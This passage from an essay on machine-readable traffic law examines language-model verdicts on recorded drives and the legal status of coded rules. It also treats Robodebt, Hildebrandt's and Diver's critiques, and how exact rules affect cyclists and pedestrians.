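Jurayj and colleagues also tried accepting an answer only if two separate attempts agreed. When GPT-5 answered directly, this cut its wrong answers from 24 to 9 and left 18 cases unanswered. A regulator could use the same method to select drives for human review, though the nine remaining errors show that a model can make the same mistake twice.

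A verdict that guides a moving car must also be fast. Simpson and colleagues say GPT-5.4 takes two to five seconds per verdict, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 27 to 67 metres. The monitor for Chinese roads needed about a millisecond. The delay does not matter for recorded drives, and the cost is modest, at roughly two cents a verdict.

Language models may be most useful where formal rules don't settle a case. For instance, a model could compare a gap between vehicles with those in earlier court decisions and suggest whether it was reasonable. For rules with settled definitions, such as speed limits and signalling distances, it makes more sense for a model to draft the formal rule once and a lawyer to correct it than for the model to make a new judgement on every drive.

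## Who decides when the code and the law disagree

A mistake in a formal rule recurs in every vehicle that uses it, because the rule gives the same result on the same data every time. Suppose the law requires drivers to leave 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist, and the code measures the gap from the side of the car. A car whose door mirror sticks out 20 centimetres passes with exactly 1.5 metres between its side and the cyclist. A court later rules that the gap starts at the mirror, which was only 1.3 metres away. Whether the company responsible for the car broke the law depends on the legal status of the code it followed.

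### Five kinds of legal status

| Status of the code | Was the overtaking unlawful? | What happens to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Private interpretation | Yes | The company corrects its own version |
| Official guidance | Yes, though the court may reduce the penalty | The authority corrects it for everybody |
| Presumption of compliance | Only if somebody rebuts the presumption | The presumption ends for that version |
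| Equal text | It depends on how the court reconciles the two texts | The legislature may have to amend one of them |
| Sole authoritative text | No | Nothing, unless a higher law overrides it |

Most machine-readable versions of traffic law are private interpretations. They encode how a company's engineers read the statute, and a court has no reason to prefer that reading to anyone else's.

Official guidance, such as England's digital traffic orders, saves companies work but leaves them with the legal risk. A company that relied on a mistake in the guidance has a good argument for leniency, and some American courts excuse people who reasonably relied on an official's statement of the law. But companies can't count on leniency, so they still need lawyers to check the legally binding text.

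A presumption of compliance offers more protection. Under EU product law, authorities already presume that a product built to an official European standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. If the court's ruling on the overtaking rule applies to the past, the company could face thousands of violations for following published code, but if it doesn't, the company pays nothing for having crowded cyclists. A reasonable compromise would protect the company from penalties until a deadline for installing the corrected rule, while still letting an injured cyclist sue for damages.

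Giving code and prose equal legal status would probably favour the code. Canada enacts its federal statutes in English and French, and both versions are law. When one is ambiguous and the other is clear, the courts start from the meaning that the two share, which is usually the clear one. If the prose of a road rule requires "1.5 metres from the vehicle", the distance could be measured from the mirror or the side. If the code measures from the side, that is the shared meaning, so the code would settle the question. This would happen wherever the legislature had left its words open, including where it did so on purpose.

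If the code is the only authoritative text, the court has no statute to read differently, so the overtaking was lawful even if every legislator meant the rule to account for the mirror.

The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021) summarises a report by Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes, who oppose enacting legislation as code. They argue that doing so would undermine the courts and give the executive too much power. They still want governments to build computer models of the law, as long as the written law prevails. The Canadian example suggests that their objection also applies to code with the same legal status as the written law.

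For road rules with settled numbers, a rebuttable presumption that the code states the law correctly seems best, because companies know what to build and the court still makes the final decision. For a rule such as "overtake safely", even a presumption may go too far, because it would give a regulator's chosen threshold much of the force of law.

### Natural and formal language under five principles

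Guintchev and colleagues consider the related question of whether the legislature should use natural or formal language to write laws that software will enforce. They take the EU's driving-time limit as their example and compare the two options under five legal principles, simplified for readers without legal training.

| Principle | Natural language | Formal language |
|---|---|---|
| Legality: authorities act only as the law allows | Fits existing procedures, but leads to more software errors | Software is more likely to match the rule, but legal systems aren't set up for it |
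| Legal certainty: people can foresee the consequences of their actions | Familiar, but leaves wide room for interpretation | Unambiguous, but most people can't read it |
| No arbitrariness: decisions need a sufficient basis | Programmers resolve ambiguities without justifying their choices | The same input always gives the same result |
| Reasons: authorities explain the law and facts behind a decision | Can express reasons, but these may not match how the software works | A proof can show that the software follows the rule, but it doesn't justify the decision |
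| Clarity: ordinary people can understand rules and decisions | Easy to read, though the software may remain a black box | Hard to read, and the data behind a decision is hard to retrieve |

The evidence from Guintchev and colleagues favors natural language for clarity and formal language for preventing arbitrary differences between programs. They leave the balance between the two to democratic choice.

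Whether a formal rule or a prose rule gives more legal certainty depends on who is using it. A manufacturer can run a formal rule on a million simulated journeys and learn exactly which ones are lawful, but a cyclist who wants to know how much room a car must leave needs the rule in ordinary language. Natural language also has an advantage on legality, because there is an established procedure for making and publishing laws written in it. But if a legislature publishes only prose, somebody else, often a private supplier, has to choose the meaning that the software will enforce, and no procedure governs that choice.

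Neither the legal text nor the formal rule is enough to explain a decision. Suppose a truck driver is fined because a program counted a Sunday-night shift in the week that was ending. A letter quoting Article 6(1) would seem to explain the fine but omit the program's choice of week, which decided the case. The formal rule would show that choice but not justify it. The driver needs both, along with the tachograph data. Guintchev and colleagues warn that working through such data could take longer than the legal deadline allows.

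Software that provably follows a formal rule applies it consistently, but that does not make the software impartial, because the rule itself may be unjustified.

### The Robodebt scheme

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government pursued hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients for debts using software that did not follow the law, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight. Unless the person supplied other evidence, the software took their annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The government then demanded repayment of benefits that the person had been entitled to.

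*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the Royal Commission's July 2023 report on the scheme as documenting large-scale harm from automated decisions without adequate legal control. The statute never authorised the averaging. Proving that the software matched its specification would not have helped, because the specification was unlawful.

Clear prose didn't prevent this either. Members of the appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not establish a debt, but the government kept using it in other cases. A right of appeal therefore protects people other than the one who appealed only if someone has a duty to change the program when an appeal succeeds.

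### Hildebrandt: code fixes past interpretations in place

Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, argues that putting legal rules into code freezes the future and scales the past. Normally a legislature enacts a rule, officials apply it, and a court may later decide that they misunderstood it. Code that both applies a rule and enforces the result combines these steps, so whoever writes it must decide in advance what the rule means in every situation, using only past experience. Programmers can keep adding exceptions, but Hildebrandt expects the exceptions always to lag behind events that a court could handle with a flexible word such as "reasonable".

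Courts can also change the meaning of a rule that contains no vague words. *The Dance of Legislation*, an article on New Zealand law, describes a statute's meaning as contingent for as long as the statute lasts. One of its examples is *Fitzgerald v R*, in which a mentally ill man received seven years in prison for kissing a stranger in the street. As written, the sentencing law required judges to impose the maximum prison term for a third serious offence. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that the law did not require a sentence so disproportionate that it breached the country's Bill of Rights. A programmer could have coded the original rule in one line and would have had no reason to include that exception.

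Hildebrandt also draws on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Many drivers now leave more than the legal minimum of 1.5 metres when they pass a cyclist, because they are nervous or polite. A car built to save time might leave exactly 1.5 metres every time. Each pass would be lawful, but cyclists would on average have less room than before.

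The best reply is that ordinary statutes also fix rules in place. A distance of 1.5 metres doesn't adapt to heavier vehicles, whether it is printed or coded. Code can even be quicker to correct. After the mirror ruling, a company could update its whole fleet in days, while many human drivers would never hear of the case. If the regulator publishes numbered versions of the code with test cases, anyone can see what changed and which cars still use the old rule.

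Governments can also limit formal rules to matters that rarely need judgement and let a monitor return "undecided" for the rest, as the German highway project did. Hildebrandt's objection is much weaker against a monitor whose verdicts a person reviews than against code that acts by itself. But somebody still has to interpret the law to decide which cases are clear.

The objection remains strong for the car itself, which has to act on the version it has. Courts would also get few chances to rule that the code is wrong if every automated car followed the same official code, because police would have nothing to ticket and companies would have nothing to appeal. A cyclist who felt crowded could complain, but few people would sue over 20 centimetres. The law would need to let cyclists' groups and others challenge the code directly, without waiting for a collision.

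Hildebrandt expects coded rules to produce more litigation and would not be surprised if legislatures responded by restricting people's right to contest those rules. That would remove the safeguard that most of these replies depend on.

### Diver: who interprets, and how people object

Diver is concerned more with who interprets a rule than with when they do it. In most constitutional systems, the people who write a rule don't get the final say on what it means. A government team that codes a rule chooses one meaning for it and also decides when a person may override the program. Adding a human supervisor doesn't solve this if the same team decides when the supervisor can step in.

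Diver tests the idea of code as law by asking what a judge should do when the code has a gap. If the judge writes an ordinary judgment, a programmer, probably employed by the executive, has to interpret it and change the code. If someone then disputes whether the new code follows the judgment, the court has to rule again. Diver concludes that code should never have legal effect.

Courts could reduce this problem by including test cases in their rulings. In the mirror case, the court could hold that a pass with 1.5 metres from the side and 1.3 from the mirror is unlawful, and that one with 1.5 from the mirror is lawful. The judge wouldn't need to read any code. The programmer would have to write a rule that gives both answers, and anybody could run the tests. Test cases work well for distances and times, but less well when the judge relies on the whole situation, because two or three examples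 would leave the programmer to guess which details mattered.

A coded rule is also harder to contest than a person's opinion. Lawyers and officials often misread the law, but people can argue with them, whereas software may give no sign that anybody made a choice. Diver cites a report by the British charity Child Poverty Action Group, which found that the software for Universal Credit, the country's main welfare benefit, departed from the legislation in places. The software also prevented staff from using workarounds, such as accepting an early claim when fairness called for it, and the people who most needed the law's protection lost it.

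For each disputed term, the authority could publish which meaning it chose, which others it rejected and why. A company fined over the mirror could then challenge that choice instead of having to guess what it was. Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes want parliament to say how officials should assess whether an automated system is reliable, including whether its interpretation of the law is sound. They also suggest that government, companies and civil society groups build the models together openly. Public access to code isn't guaranteed. In Spain, the foundation Civio had to go to court to seek the source code of a program that decides who qualifies for an electricity discount.

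Diver's suggestion that coded rules should look technical is less convincing. The suggestion is meant to stop people from expecting code that reads like ordinary language to be just as flexible. Languages such as RegelSpraak do carry that risk, but making the rules harder to read would also make them harder to challenge. A notice at the top, stating that the code is one official interpretation and explaining how to dispute it, would deal with most of the problem.

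Hildebrandt similarly proposes that any automated decision should come with at least an explanation of how the system works, a separate legal justification from whoever uses it, and a right to appeal to an independent court. A company could meet these requirements for a recorded violation, but they are less useful to a pedestrian waiting for a gap in the traffic, who can't appeal against a car that fails to stop.

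So appeals, tests and published reasons answer much of Diver's criticism, provided that the written law prevails over the code. But a small group of people still chooses which meaning of the law goes into the code, and that choice takes effect everywhere before any court has considered it.

### Exact rules and other road users

Much of what happens on a road depends on customs that are not written into law. A driver with priority lets another car out of a side street, or a cyclist and a driver settle who goes first with a glance. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) describes such customs as one of four layers that govern driving, along with physics, legal duties and advice. The UK's Highway Code contains both legal duties and advice, and ignoring even the advice, which it marks with "should", can count against a driver in court.

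Tennant and colleagues fear that software will merge these layers into one, make flexible rules rigid, and apply them identically in places with different habits. An engineer at a self-driving company told them that the company's rules might be better than the existing ones, and asked, "why wouldn't we change the law to follow these rules?"

Exact rules can also protect people whom custom serves badly. Tennant and colleagues point out that authorities could for the first time enforce a measured passing distance. A custom that depends on courtesy favours road users who have less to fear from a collision, and cyclists are rarely among them. Whether making a rule exact helps or harms cyclists therefore depends on the rule.

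Strict yielding rules help pedestrians most. Someone who knows that an automated car will always stop can cross without having to guess a driver's intentions, which matters especially to people who walk slowly or see poorly. The car's passengers and the drivers behind it lose time, and how much they lose depends heavily on the definition of yielding. Suppose people step into a busy shopping street at random, on average once every two seconds, and the car may go only when it has a long enough gap.

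| Gap the car needs | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 32 seconds |

A strict definition might require the whole crossing to stay clear of pedestrians for six seconds, while a looser one might require only the car's half to stay clear for three. Doubling the required gap between pedestrians makes the car's average wait eight times as long. In practice, some pedestrians would wave the car through, but others would learn that it always gives way and would no longer wait for a gap in traffic.

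Operators would then have a strong reason to ask for barriers along the pavement or fines for crossing in the wrong place. Similarly, in the 1920s the American car lobby promoted the idea of the "jaywalker", and many states went on to restrict where people could cross. In Britain, Mervyn O'Gorman, the architect of the Highway Code, was also vice-chairman of the Royal Automobile Club. According to Tennant and colleagues, he urged tolerance of speeding drivers and more control over how pedestrians crossed. The Code's first edition, in 1931, carried advertisements for motoring organisations.

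Tennant and colleagues want a democratic debate about the new rules, but observe that the discussion has begun in the specialised language of technical standards. This favours companies, because they can afford to send engineers to the meetings and know what their vehicles can do. If a residents' group asks for a larger gap and a manufacturer replies that this would stop traffic, the group may have no answer. Companies have to take part, because a rule that no car can follow is useless. But how a car's software ranks safety, legality and progress also affects people who never ride in one, and they have as much right to influence that ranking as passengers do.

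How the numbers are chosen can also exclude people. Many of the Chinese monitor's thresholds are based on when other drivers braked or swerved. This is a sensible way to find out what drivers tolerate, but it builds their present habits into the rule and can't show how much room a cyclist wants. Members of a walking or cycling group may be unable to check a formula for yielding, but they could watch recordings of cars passing at different speeds and distances and say which they would accept. Engineers could then fit the thresholds to both those answers and the drivers' behaviour, and the regulator would have to explain in public how it weighed the two.
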